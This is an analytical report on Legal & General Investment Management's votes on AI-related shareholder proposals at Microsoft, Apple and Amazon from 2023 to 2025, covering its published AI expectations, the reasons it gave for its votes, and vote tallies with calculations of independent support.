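# Legal & General Investment Management's votes on AI resolutions at Microsoft, Apple and Amazon

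## LGIM, shareholder proposals and what LGIM expects of companies on AI

Legal & General Investment Management (LGIM) is a large British asset manager that votes its clients' shares at the annual meetings of US technology companies. Between December 2023 and December 2025, shareholders of Microsoft, Apple and Amazon voted on proposals about artificial intelligence, most of which asked the board to report on a particular risk. In October 2023, before the first of these votes, LGIM published its own list of what companies should do about AI.

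### The investor

LGIM is the asset management arm of the insurer Legal & General. It managed £1.159 trillion at the end of 2023, according to *Active ownership* (2024), its annual account of voting and engagement. Legal & General's half-year results of August 2026, *Simpler, more focused L&G delivers 11% Core Operating EPS growth* (2026), put the latest figure at £1.2 trillion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in 2024 Legal & General combined LGIM with its alternative assets division, Legal & General Capital, to create L&G Asset Management, according to The FS Forum's *L&G Asset Management appoints CMO*. L&G Asset Management is the current name, but the documents on AI from 2023 and early 2024 use LGIM.

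A large share of LGIM's equity money is in index funds, which hold the companies in a market index roughly in proportion to their size. A manager who dislikes how Microsoft handles AI cannot sell Microsoft out of such a fund, because the fund would then stop tracking its index. The manager is left with voting and engagement, meaning the meetings and letters in which an investor asks a company to change something. LGIM also makes the "universal owner" argument, that an investor with a slice of the whole economy bears the costs that one company pushes onto others. If a chatbot spreads false information or a model infringes copyright, other companies in the same fund may suffer some of the damage.

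LGIM's votes carry limited weight because even a trillion-pound manager owns a small part of any one company. In October 2023 LGIM recalled all the shares it had lent out in the Italian bank Mediobanca to vote in a close contest over board seats. The side it backed won with 52.6%, and LGIM estimated its own contribution at just under one percentage point. A holding of that size rarely decides a vote, so much of LGIM's influence has to come from what it tells boards and other investors.

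### How a US shareholder proposal works

A shareholder needs very little stock to file a proposal. Under the version of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-8 that applied to the meetings discussed here, a filer had to have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words including the supporting argument. The company must receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before the meeting. Microsoft sends its proxy statement in October and meets in December, so its deadline falls in June.

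Some proposals never reach a vote. The filer may withdraw the proposal in return for a promise from the company, or the company may ask SEC staff not to object if it leaves the proposal off the ballot (a no-action request). Otherwise the company prints the proposal in the proxy statement, usually followed by the board's argument against it. Proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which recommend how investors should vote, then publish their views. Institutions like LGIM vote electronically before the meeting, where the filer or a representative presents the proposal.

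Filers word these proposals as requests because a proposal that ordered directors to act would risk exclusion as improper under state law. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon are incorporated in Washington, California and Delaware respectively, and all three states give the board the authority to run the company. The vote is therefore advisory, and even 60% support would not oblige the board to act. However, ISS may recommend votes against directors whose board disregarded a proposal that won a majority.

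Most proposals fall far short of a majority, but a filer needs much less support to resubmit one. A company may leave out a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the past five years, most recently within the past three, and support at the last vote was too low. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more. The SEC raised these thresholds in 2020 from 3%, 6% and 10%. Support is measured as votes for divided by the total of votes for and against, so abstentions don't count.

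If a proposal wins 4% at its first vote, the company can thus keep it off the ballot for three years. A proposal that wins 12% can return the next year, but must then reach 15% to qualify for a third vote. A large investor's vote can therefore affect whether a proposal returns, even when that proposal is certain to lose.

### How LGIM casts and publishes its votes

LGIM's Investment Stewardship team had 26 members at the end of 2023 and voted on 148,794 resolutions that year, 3,713 of them from shareholders. That is more than 5,700 resolutions per team member, far too many to study individually. LGIM therefore sets standing instructions in its own detailed voting policy, votes through ISS's ProxyExchange platform, and overrides the instructions when a company has provided information that justifies a different vote. It does not automatically follow ISS's recommendations, and by its own count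 voted differently from them about 13.1% of the time in 2023.

Most of the clients' shares are held in pooled funds, and LGIM votes all the shares over which it has discretion in the same way. A small number of clients vote under their own policies, and a pass-through service developed by LGIM and the company Tumelo lets some pooled-fund investors vote in proportion to their stake. LGIM also lends out shares in markets other than the UK and does not usually recall them for routine meetings, though it always keeps some in each stock. At a US company, LGIM therefore votes a large block of shares the same way, but the block may be smaller than its clients' total holding.

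LGIM's public online database lists its votes back to January 2017. LGIM adds each vote within about a day of the meeting and gives a reason for every vote against management. Because boards nearly always oppose shareholder proposals, this commits LGIM to explaining its vote when it supports an AI proposal, but not when it sides with the board against one. Its refusals are therefore harder to interpret than its support. Form N-PX, the annual US regulatory filing that LGIM planned to make from August 2024, doesn't help explain these votes because it covers only votes on executive pay.

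LGIM announces some of its votes in advance. Since 2021 it has published these pre-declarations in blog posts that give the company, the resolution and its intended vote. In late 2022, for example, LGIM told Pearson, the British education company, that it objected to an outsized pension contribution for the chief executive. It then pre-declared its vote against the pay policy before the April 2023 meeting, where 46.4% of votes went against the policy. It is impossible to say how much of that dissent came from the announcement, as other investors may have had the same objection. LGIM pre-declares a vote only when it considers the issue critical or the company is part of an engagement programme, so the absence of a pre-declaration is not evidence of how it voted.

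Pre-declaring votes is one step in LGIM's escalation process. LGIM begins by publishing its minimum expectations and talking to the company, typically over 18 to 36 months. If that fails, it may work with other investors, vote against directors or particular resolutions, pre-declare those votes, and publicly name companies that persistently fall short. It can also file its own proposals, such as one at McDonald's in 2023 on the use of antimicrobials in farm animals, which won 18% of the vote. Selling the shares is a last resort, open only to funds whose mandates allow it, and LGIM calls divestment "a blunt and often ineffective tool".

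LGIM often supports shareholder proposals. ShareAction, a British campaign group for responsible investment, found that LGIM backed 92% of the shareholder resolutions in ShareAction's 2023 review, up from 87% the year before. The rate was lower on climate alone: in a press release, LGIM (2024) reported supporting 111 of the 145 climate-related proposals on which it voted in 2023. A vote for an AI proposal is therefore weak evidence of any special concern about AI, and the reasons LGIM gives for the vote are more informative.

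### The 2023 expectations

LGIM's *CIO autumn update* (2023), a collection of essays on AI and investment, sets out what the firm wants from companies. John Hoeppner, its head of US stewardship, wrote the essay on engagement. He described the team as optimistic about AI's effect on productivity, then listed risks including data privacy, intellectual property, workforce transitions and trust in the information environment. LGIM has nine baseline expectations of companies.

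| Heading | What LGIM asks of the company |
|---|---|
| Governance | Name a director or board committee that answers for AI strategy and the oversight of AI risk |
| Governance | Train the board at least once a year on the AI risks of its own business, and consider using outside experts |
| Risk management | Assess the safety risks of products throughout the business cycle, human rights included, looking both upstream and downstream (for example at data and at clients); with high-risk systems, consider adding outside assessments |
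| Risk management | Make AI systems explainable |
| Risk management | Identify high-risk systems or inputs, and describe present or planned steps to reduce the risk |
| Risk management | Ask outside groups and civil society for their views on high-risk systems |
| Risk management | Give people a reasonable way to complain or seek a remedy when AI causes harm |
| Transparency | Publish governance policies and risk processes regularly |
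| Transparency | Make clear to customers or civil society when a service uses AI |

Some of these expectations are less demanding than they may appear. Computer scientists call a system explainable if people can account for its individual outputs, which is very hard to achieve with large neural networks. LGIM wants the board and the relevant parts of the business to be able to describe a system's inputs, processes and outputs, a standard that a competent briefing could meet. LGIM also says that companies with high-risk systems "should consider" outside assessment, but the list does not require an audit.

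"Upstream" includes where a company gets the data to train its models, and "downstream" includes what its customers do with the product. Shareholders have filed AI proposals on both subjects.

All nine items concern process and disclosure. None prohibits a particular use of AI or sets a numerical target, and LGIM asks companies to commit resources in proportion to their risk exposure and business model. This makes compliance hard to judge from outside. LGIM acknowledged the difficulty at the time, noting that companies disclosed little and data providers had not yet settled on what to measure. It hoped that publishing its expectations would prompt companies to act, and it promised to escalate its engagement with those that fell short.

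LGIM also divides companies into those that make AI systems and those that use them, such as a retailer that buys a customer-service chatbot. Both face the same nine items, but LGIM gives the makers more scrutiny because they will carry more of the liabilities.

During 2023 LGIM engaged on AI with what it called the four largest US tech firms building AI systems as products: Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. LGIM did not explain why it left out Amazon, which is odd because Amazon was worth considerably more than Meta at the end of 2023 and its cloud division was already selling access to AI models. The list covers only engagement on AI, so LGIM may well have spoken to Amazon about other things, but only the votes at Microsoft and Apple have a documented conversation about AI behind them. Legal & General's *Governance*, an undated web page, names the same four companies for 2024.

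### Later versions and votes against directors

LGIM's expectations have changed little since 2023. Its 2024 report restated them without the item on consulting outside groups and civil society, but LGIM presented that version as a summary, so the omission is weak evidence that it changed its mind. The accompanying press release was shorter still and also left out the item on remedy for people harmed by AI.

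In February 2026, the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action still treated LGIM's October 2023 text as current. Its brief *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) quotes the list in full, including the item on civil society, beside a similar list from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Majority Action credits both investors with asking for independent assessments and audits. That description fits the Norwegian text, which calls for independent verification and regular audits, better than LGIM's.

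When LGIM published its AI expectations, it did not attach a rule that it would vote against directors who failed to meet them, so the expectations carry less weight than they would with one. LGIM does use voting sanctions on other subjects. In 2023 it identified 342 companies for sanctions over climate standards and voted against 265 US companies over share classes with unequal voting rights. LGIM's *Global corporate governance and responsible investment policy* (2024), dated four months after the AI expectations, has a heading for cybersecurity in its contents but none for AI. The policy does commit LGIM to opposing anyone who serves as both chair and chief executive. Satya Nadella held both posts at Microsoft throughout the period, so a vote by LGIM against him would not by itself indicate a complaint about AI.

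Other investors have written AI into their voting rules. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, will consider voting against the responsible director where it finds both egregious social impact and inadequate governance of AI. The public pension funds of San Francisco and Vermont have adopted milder rules, which apply once poor oversight has harmed shareholders. Majority Action groups these three as investors with AI language in their voting policies, and lists LGIM separately as having standalone expectations on AI. This suggests that LGIM had not adopted a rule on voting against directors over AI by February 2026. It is not conclusive, because Majority Action was identifying early movers and did not attempt a full survey. Whether LGIM's 2025 or 2026 voting policies contain such a rule remains unconfirmed.

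## How LGIM voted and the reasons it gave

LGIM's votes on shareholder proposals are the best evidence of how it applies its AI expectations. It explained only two of those votes in advance, one at Apple and one at Amazon, both in 2024. For most of the others, the evidence comes from a third-party survey, *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), which tabulated how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals at US companies between December 2023 and March 2025. Seven of the 15 were at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon. LGIM supported 11 of the 15 (73%), close to the European average of 77% and far above the US average of 30%.

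The survey contains at least one error. For an Alphabet proposal about targeted advertising, its table lists LGIM as voting for, but its list of reasons lists LGIM as voting against. The reason given is identical to LGIM's reason on a different Alphabet proposal. The same mismatch appears for three other managers, which suggests an editing error. For Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, the table agrees with LGIM's reasons wherever the survey prints them, but three of the seven votes have neither a printed reason nor a second source.

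### Microsoft, December 2023

Arjuna Capital, a US investment firm, filed the misinformation proposal on behalf of Krist Novoselic, a co-founder of the band Nirvana. It worked with Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, and the co-filers were Ekō, Azzad Asset Management and two charitable foundations, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft investors weigh in on generative artificial intelligence's mis and disinformation problem*. The filers asked the board for an annual report on the risks to Microsoft's business and to public welfare from the company's role in generating or spreading false information through AI. The report would also cover any steps Microsoft planned in response and how well they worked.

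*AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in a database kept by the UN-backed investor network PRI, gives the filers' argument. Microsoft had reportedly invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and had put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine, a year before a US presidential election. The filers also saw a legal risk, because Section 230, the US law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, might not cover text that a company's own model writes. Open MIC's director, Michael Connor, said in *Shareholders Demand Transparency from Microsoft on Material Risks of AI-Powered Disinformation* (2023) that it was not enough for Microsoft to claim that it had dealt with the threat.

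LGIM voted against the Microsoft proposal in 2023, two months after publishing its AI expectations. Stewart and Meng report the vote but give no reason from LGIM. Aberdeen, another British manager that voted against, called the concern valid but thought Microsoft already published enough and had satisfactory oversight. Norges Bank Investment Management, whose AI expectations resemble LGIM's, voted for the proposal. LGIM gave a reason when the proposal returned a year later, but by then Microsoft had published a new report on responsible AI, so that reason is weak evidence of what LGIM thought in 2023.

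### Apple, February 2024

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, asked Apple to publish a report on its use of AI in its business operations and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple could leave out proprietary or privileged information. The federation's concerns included the effect of AI on jobs.

Of the votes covered here, this one is the best documented. LGIM (2024) announced in a blog post on its voting intentions that it would vote for the proposal, against the board's recommendation. It said AI could create long-term value but also significant risks from data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and workforce transitions. It also counted society's trust in AI as a material risk. It cited its baseline expectations, which it said apply particularly to companies that develop AI systems.

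Apple had announced plans to expand its use of generative AI, but LGIM said the company disclosed very little about how it managed AI risks and had published no principles or guidelines for its own use of AI. LGIM thought this put Apple behind its peers and increased its exposure to regulatory and other risks. LGIM had met Apple to discuss the subject, but Apple "did not commit to increasing transparency and disclosures around AI at this time".

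LGIM voted for the report because Apple disclosed too little and had declined, in a meeting, to promise to disclose more. LGIM and the AFL-CIO overlapped on jobs, since LGIM's list of risks includes "workforce transitions", but LGIM's criticism of Apple did not address layoffs or automation.

LGIM's *Quarterly engagement report* (2024) confirms that it voted as announced. LGIM classed the vote as significant because digitisation is one of its six global stewardship themes. Two outside surveys also support this account of its voting. One of them, AFL-CIO (2024), checked how investment managers voted on 24 proposals it considered important to workers, including the Apple one, and found that LGIM had supported all 24. On the same list, ISS and Glass Lewis each scored 17 out of 24, and Vanguard supported none of the 22 it voted on.

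### Amazon, May 2024

Amazon faced 13 shareholder proposals in May 2024, and LGIM announced its votes on four of them in advance. Of those four, only Resolution 6 related to AI. It asked for a report on customer due diligence, the checks a company makes on who buys its technology and how they use it. PRI's *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC* does not name the filer. The supporting argument was that Amazon's cloud business serves governments with records of human rights abuse. Its examples included a biometric database for the US Department of Homeland Security, an Israeli government cloud contract, and Ring doorbell videos that Amazon gave to police without the owners' consent at least 11 times in 2022.

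LGIM had voted for a similar request in 2023 and said it would do so again. It acknowledged that Amazon reviewed products such as Ring and Rekognition, its image recognition software, and had used outside parties to strengthen some policies, but it wanted Amazon to disclose more about this work. It said Amazon's coverage and reporting of risks "falls short of our baseline expectations surrounding AI", and asked in particular for more information on internal education about AI. The closest of LGIM's baseline expectations to this request is annual training for the board, though LGIM may have meant staff as well.

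This is a notable criticism of a company that was not on LGIM's list of AI engagements for 2023. The evidence for the vote is weaker than at Apple. PRI's database also lists LGIM as supporting Resolution 6, but it refers readers to LGIM's blog post, so both rest on the same statement of how LGIM intended to vote.

In a separate proposal, the AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a new board committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI. LGIM did not announce its vote on this proposal in advance. The committee could meet employees, customers and suppliers, and hire its own experts. In its supporting statement, available in PRI's database, the AFL-CIO cites a contract to analyse military drone footage and an experimental hiring tool that Amazon reportedly scrapped in 2018 because it had learned to favour men. The AFL-CIO argues that a dedicated committee would make clear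 which directors are responsible for these risks.

LGIM voted for the committee, according to Stewart and Meng, because it supports "sufficient board oversight and education" on engagement themes such as AI. That fits its expectation on board responsibility for AI, but the AFL-CIO's request went further than this minimum. Amazon could have met LGIM's expectation by giving the job to an existing committee or even to one director.

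Sixteen days later, LGIM voted against a milder proposal at Alphabet, which asked only for the existing audit committee's charter to be amended to make the committee clearly responsible for overseeing AI. This request was much closer to what LGIM's expectations require, but LGIM said Alphabet's existing board structure appeared adequate. The two votes are consistent if LGIM was judging how well each board already oversaw AI, but less so if it was judging the requests themselves. LGIM's published reasons are too brief to tell which it was doing.

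### Microsoft, December 2024

Microsoft shareholders voted on three AI proposals in December 2024. One made the same request as the 2023 misinformation proposal. Open MIC, Arjuna Capital and Ekō had refiled it in July, even though Microsoft had published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May. They accepted that the report gave more information about how Microsoft develops and deploys generative AI, but said it did not adequately assess the risks of misinformation to the company and the public, or the effectiveness of Microsoft's response.

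LGIM again voted against the resolution, and this time Stewart and Meng report its reason. LGIM considered Microsoft "at the present time" a leader in its disclosures, governance processes and the steps it was taking on the risks of generative AI. Aviva, which voted for the resolution, thought Microsoft still reported too little on whether its measures worked. Glass Lewis (2024) also recommended voting for it. LGIM's reason addresses whether Microsoft takes AI risk seriously, but not the filers' narrower point about whether its measures work.

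The data sourcing proposal asked for an annual report on the risks of using external data unethically or improperly to develop and train AI, what Microsoft does to reduce them, and how it measures success. The supporting statement in PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, which does not name the filer, refers to allegations that OpenAI scraped personal information from the web and to the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It also criticises Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what a user does and makes them searchable.

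LGIM voted for this one. Stewart and Meng give no reason from LGIM, so it isn't clear why it wanted more disclosure from Microsoft, a leader in disclosure. Aberdeen, which split its votes the same way, explained that it found Microsoft's reporting on copyright limited to a pledge to prevent infringement, with no detailed strategy. LGIM may have had the same concern.

The remaining proposal, on the AI tools that Microsoft sells to oil and gas companies, asked for a report on the risks to Microsoft of helping customers develop new oil and gas production. LGIM voted against it, again without publishing a reason. The vote is surprising because LGIM puts so much weight on climate. Several European managers, including Nordea and HSBC, voted for the proposal. Aberdeen also voted against, because Microsoft already required energy companies buying customised services to have a target for their operational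 emissions. Glass Lewis recommended voting against it.

### The 2025 proposals

In February 2025, Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal similar to the data sourcing one, about the use of external data to train Apple's AI. Stewart and Meng report that LGIM voted for it because investors would benefit from more disclosure on Apple's use of AI and its internal governance. LGIM had explained its Apple vote a year earlier in the same words, although the 2025 proposal was about where training data comes from. Aviva gave a reason specific to the request, citing Apple's partnership with OpenAI and a lawsuit over eavesdropping by Siri, Apple's voice assistant. LGIM's wording looks like a stock reason, and shows little more than that LGIM still thought Apple disclosed too little about AI.

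Amazon's 2025 meeting had two AI proposals. One asked for an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees oversee the human rights risks of AI. The text in PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* reuses much of the AFL-CIO's 2024 argument, including the hiring tool and the drone contract, but asks for an outside review instead of a new committee. The other proposal repeated the Microsoft request on external data. PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC* includes allegations that Amazon had weak controls on employees' access to customer data and that its business chatbot, Q, had leaked confidential information. PRI does not name who filed either proposal, and LGIM's votes on both are unconfirmed.

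The data request returned to Microsoft's ballot in December 2025 almost unchanged. The supporting statement in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* adds that Microsoft was now developing its own models and had published no measure of how well its data ethics work was going.

A human rights proposal was about whether Microsoft's checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, the filer relied mainly on reports that Israel had used Microsoft technology in attacks on Palestinian civilians. Microsoft had said that its reviews found no evidence of such harm, but that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers.

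The remaining request was for a report on the risks of generative AI that is biased against religious or political views. PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* attacks Microsoft's rules against hate speech and misinformation, which the filer considered vague enough to censor legitimate opinions. PRI does not identify the filers of these three proposals, and LGIM's votes on them are unconfirmed.

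### Whether the votes follow the expectations

Each proposal with a known or declared LGIM vote can be matched to one of the baseline expectations.

| Proposal | Closest expectation | LGIM's vote | Source for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2023, misinformation | Identify high-risk systems and describe steps to reduce the risk | Against | Stewart and Meng |
| Apple 2024, use of AI and ethical guidelines | Publish governance policies and risk processes | For | LGIM's pre-declaration and LGIM's quarterly report; both surveys |
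| Amazon 2024, customer due diligence | Assess risks downstream, human rights included | For (declared) | LGIM's pre-declaration |
| Amazon 2024, AI committee | Name a responsible director or board committee | For | Stewart and Meng |
| Microsoft 2024, misinformation | Identify high-risk systems and describe steps to reduce the risk | Against | Stewart and Meng |
| Microsoft 2024, data sourcing | Assess risks upstream, such as in data | For | Stewart and Meng |
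| Microsoft 2024, oil and gas | Assess risks downstream | Against | Stewart and Meng |
| Apple 2025, external data | Assess risks upstream, such as in data | For | Stewart and Meng |

The expectations are broad enough to cover all eight requests, including the three that LGIM rejected, so a proposal's subject is a poor predictor of LGIM's vote. The clearest example is misinformation. In May and June 2024, LGIM supported requests on this subject at Meta and Alphabet, saying that more disclosure would help shareholders evaluate Alphabet's approach. Six months later, it rejected a nearly identical request at Microsoft because it considered Microsoft a leader.

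LGIM's opinion of the company explains more of its votes. Of the four AI proposals it opposed in Stewart and Meng's sample of 15, three were at Microsoft and the other was the Alphabet charter amendment. In explaining its votes against the amendment and Microsoft's 2024 misinformation proposal, LGIM wrote that the company was already doing enough. It had publicly criticised Apple and Amazon for falling short on AI, and it supported every AI proposal at those companies for which there is evidence of its vote. This is how one would expect an investor to use a list of minimum standards, supporting requests only at companies that fall below them.

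The oil and gas vote fits less well, because the proposal was about what customers do with Microsoft's technology, and LGIM had declared support for a request on much the same subject at Amazon in May. The expectations mention human rights but not climate, so LGIM may have treated the proposal as a climate question and judged it under other policies. LGIM gave no reason for the vote, so this explanation is a guess.

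### Whether the filer's politics mattered

LGIM openly considers the aims behind a proposal, and calls proposals "misleading" when they are meant to undermine a company's environmental or social efforts, even if their titles suggest support. In 2024 it announced votes against several such proposals, including one asking the Canadian oil company Suncor to drop its net zero pledge. At Amazon it opposed Resolution 5, which requested a board committee on the financial impact of the company's policy positions. It objected to the supporting statement, whose wording conflicted with LGIM's diversity policies.

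The same distinction may explain another LGIM vote at Apple's February 2024 meeting, where it supported the AI report. The *Implementation Statement* of UTC (UK) Pension Scheme, an LGIM client, records that LGIM voted against a report on the risks of leaving "viewpoint and ideological diversity" out of Apple's equal employment policy.

None of these was an AI proposal. The closest AI equivalent is the 2025 censorship proposal at Microsoft, but LGIM's vote on it is unknown. The data sourcing proposals give a little more evidence. Their supporting statements are hostile to Microsoft and OpenAI, but the complaints are about privacy, copyright and regulation, and LGIM's own expectations cover data. LGIM supported the two on which its vote is known. Its stated objection to misleading proposals depends on their purpose and wording, so it could still vote for a text it agrees with from a filer whose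 politics it dislikes.

LGIM shares some of the unions' aims, so its support for the AFL-CIO's proposals at Apple and Amazon does not show that it ignores who files a proposal. In 2024, living wage proposals were filed at Walmart and Target on behalf of its US arm, and LGIM supported a proposal on freedom of association at the same Amazon meeting.

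## How much support the proposals received

None of the AI proposals at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon won a majority. Support ranged from 0.7% to 37.5%, and only two of the fourteen proposals won more than 30%.

US companies report vote counts to the SEC on Form 8-K. The counts below come from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2023) and *Form 8-K* (2024), Apple's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025), and Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). The December 2025 counts come from the final results Microsoft (2025) published on its website. The oil and gas request appears twice because it returned to Microsoft's ballot in 2025. LGIM's vote on it that year is unconfirmed.

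| Company and date | Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 7 December 2023 | Misinformation | 1,075.1 | 4,003.6 | 21.2% |
| Apple, 28 February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 3,333.2 | 5,549.2 | 37.5% |
| Amazon, 22 May 2024 | Customer due diligence | 1,248.3 | 6,184.4 | 16.8% |
| Amazon, 22 May 2024 | AI committee | 730.0 | 6,791.6 | 9.7% |
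| Microsoft, 10 December 2024 | Misinformation | 956.6 | 4,167.6 | 18.7% |
| Microsoft, 10 December 2024 | Data sourcing | 1,803.3 | 3,179.2 | 36.2% |
| Microsoft, 10 December 2024 | Oil and gas | 498.9 | 4,641.0 | 9.7% |
| Apple, 25 February 2025 | External data | 1,041.9 | 7,963.2 | 11.6% |
| Amazon, 21 May 2025 | Assessment of board oversight of AI | 791.2 | 6,914.1 | 10.3% |
| Amazon, 21 May 2025 | Data usage | 829.6 | 6,856.6 | 10.8% |
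| Microsoft, 5 December 2025 | Data usage | 683.9 | 4,435.8 | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 5 December 2025 | Human rights due diligence | 1,336.9 | 3,738.3 | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 5 December 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | 35.5 | 5,104.2 | 0.7% |
| Microsoft, 5 December 2025 | Oil and gas | 448.0 | 4,671.2 | 8.8% |

### What the percentages leave out

The support levels exclude abstentions, as do Microsoft's own percentages. Counting abstentions as votes cast usually makes little difference. For example, it lowers the 2024 oil and gas result from 9.7% to 9.6%.

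Counting abstentions lowers the support figure more when a big investor abstains. Microsoft shareholders abstained on the data sourcing proposal with 217 million shares, about three times as many as on the misinformation proposal at the same meeting. State Street, Microsoft's third-largest shareholder, was among those abstaining, according to Stewart and Meng. Counting all the abstentions would reduce support from 36.2% to 34.7%.

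Many small shareholders hold their stock through a broker and never send voting instructions. The broker may vote those shares on routine matters such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals, so companies list them separately as broker non-votes. Apple had 3.3 billion broker non-votes in February 2024. If these and the abstentions had counted as votes cast, support for the AI report would have been 26.9% instead of 37.5%.

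### Independent support

Founders and other insiders nearly always side with the board, so a low support level can hide stronger support among everyone else. Independent support corrects for this:

independent support = support level ÷ (1 − insiders' share of votes cast)

The formula assumes that the insiders voted all their shares against the proposal. Amazon's main insider is its founder, Jeff Bezos. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Amazon.com, Inc* (2025) put his holding at 8.57% of 10,612 million shares, or about 909 million. Shareholders cast 7,705 million votes for or against the assessment of board oversight, so Bezos had 11.8% of the votes cast. This is higher than 8.57% because many other shares went unvoted. Dividing the support level of 10.27% by 0.882 gives independent support of 11.6%. The same calculation raises support for the data usage proposal from 10.8% to 12.2%.

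Estimates of independent support depend slightly on who counts as an insider. Glass Lewis puts Amazon's total inside ownership at 10.3%, which would raise independent support for the board assessment to 12.0%. Some published figures may already exclude insiders' shares. *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025), from ICCR, a US coalition of investors that file proposals, lists 23.2% support for a request about data centres and climate commitments. Amazon's own counts give 20.1%, or between 22.8% and 23.4% without insiders' shares.

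Excluding insiders' votes changes the result slightly at Amazon and negligibly at Microsoft, where insiders own almost no shares. The change is very large at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Stewart and Meng calculate that a misinformation proposal at Meta won 17% of all votes but 54% of independent ones, and that a similar proposal at Alphabet rose from 18% to 46%. Comparing raw support at Amazon and Meta would therefore be misleading.

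### LGIM's weight in the count

LGIM was Apple's tenth-largest shareholder in early 2024, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. Its parent, Legal & General, held 115.1 million Apple shares at the end of 2023 (HoldingsIntel) and 113.1 million at the end of March 2024 (Equibles, *Legal & General Group Plc Holdings in AAPL*). Both figures come from 13F filings, the quarterly reports of US shareholdings that large managers send to the SEC.

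Apple's shareholders cast 8,882 million votes for or against the AI proposal, so Legal & General's 115.1 million shares amounted to about 1.3% of the total. Support would have fallen from 37.5% to 36.2% if LGIM had voted all of those shares against the proposal, and to 36.7% if it had abstained. These drops are upper limits on LGIM's effect, because the group's holding may include shares that it had lent out or that clients voted themselves.

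LGIM had about the same weight at Microsoft. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Microsoft Corporation* (2024) put its stake at 0.88%, or about 65 million shares. If LGIM had voted for the 2024 misinformation proposal instead of against it, support would have been 19.9% rather than 18.7%.

An investor of LGIM's size could decide whether a proposal qualifies for another vote only if the result is within about one percentage point of the threshold. The closest result was for the data usage proposal at Microsoft in December 2025, which won 13.4% and needed 15% to be sure of a third vote. If LGIM held the same stake as a year earlier, switching its vote would not have closed that gap.

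### How other large investors voted

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street have much more influence on these results. Stewart and Meng found that Vanguard and State Street supported none of the 15 AI proposals in their survey, and that BlackRock supported one, at Alphabet. The three together held 20.4% of Microsoft in late 2024, according to Glass Lewis. If they voted all those shares, they cast about 30% of the votes, and a proposal they all opposed would have needed about 71% of the remaining votes to pass.

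The effect was similar at Apple. Lindsey Stewart told ESG Investor that if BlackRock, Vanguard and Berkshire Hathaway, which held about a fifth of the stock, did not back the 2024 proposal, close to a majority of the other shareholders might have. This may be an underestimate, because a fifth of Apple's stock was about 3.2 billion shares, more than a third of the votes cast. If the three investors voted all their shares against the proposal, about 58% of the remaining votes were in favour. BlackRock and Vanguard did vote against it, but Berkshire Hathaway's vote is unconfirmed.

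These very large managers voted against almost every proposal, so the large differences in support come from investors who voted for some proposals and against others. In Stewart and Meng's tables, 22 of the 35 managers supported the Apple proposal in 2024, including all 15 European managers. Only 11 supported the proposal for an AI committee at Amazon three months later. LGIM supported both. Norges Bank Investment Management supported only the Apple proposal, and said it saw no significant gaps in how Amazon managed or reported the risk.

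### Why support varied

Glass Lewis's recommendations don't predict the results well. At Microsoft in December 2024, Glass Lewis supported the misinformation and data sourcing proposals and opposed the oil and gas one, which won less support than either. But it also opposed a request about data operations in human rights hotspots, which won 32.0%. At Amazon in 2025, Glass Lewis supported the data usage report and opposed the assessment of board oversight, saying that the filer had not shown how the board had failed, but the two results were only half a percentage point apart. The data centre proposal, which Glass Lewis also opposed, won about twice as much support as either.

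ISS, the larger of the two advisers, may have had more effect. It recommended voting for the 2024 Apple proposal because it thought Apple's guidelines did not adequately address AI risks, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Apple faces pressure from major shareholders to disclose AI practices*. ISS's recommendations on the other proposals are unconfirmed, including its recommendation on the data sourcing proposal at Microsoft, the only other proposal to win more than 30% of the vote.

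Asking for a new board committee probably reduces support. Amazon's AI committee proposal won 9.7%, while two other requests for new committees at the same meeting won 6.6% (on public policy) and 0.6% (on the financial impact of policy positions). The proposal for a customer due diligence report won 16.8%. At Alphabet, the proposed change to the audit committee's charter had 19% independent support, compared with 46% for the misinformation report. But eight of the twelve report requests in the table also won less than 20%.

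Existing disclosure explains some of the variation in support. Apple had published little about its management of AI risk before the 37.5% vote. Support for the misinformation proposal at Microsoft fell from 21.2% to 18.7% after the company published its first report on responsible AI. Stewart and Meng found that many of the managers who explained a vote against thought the company's policies or disclosures were already sufficient, and none said the issue was immaterial.

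Disclosure is a much less convincing explanation for the votes on the data proposals. Shareholders voted on four nearly identical requests within a year, and support was 36.2% at Microsoft, 11.6% at Apple, 10.8% at Amazon and then 13.4% at Microsoft again. LGIM still thought Apple disclosed too little when its shareholders voted. Stewart and Meng's tables show some of the change. Invesco, Principal and Fidelity International supported the request at Microsoft in December 2024 but opposed it at Apple eleven weeks later. State Street moved from abstaining to voting against, while Aviva became more supportive.

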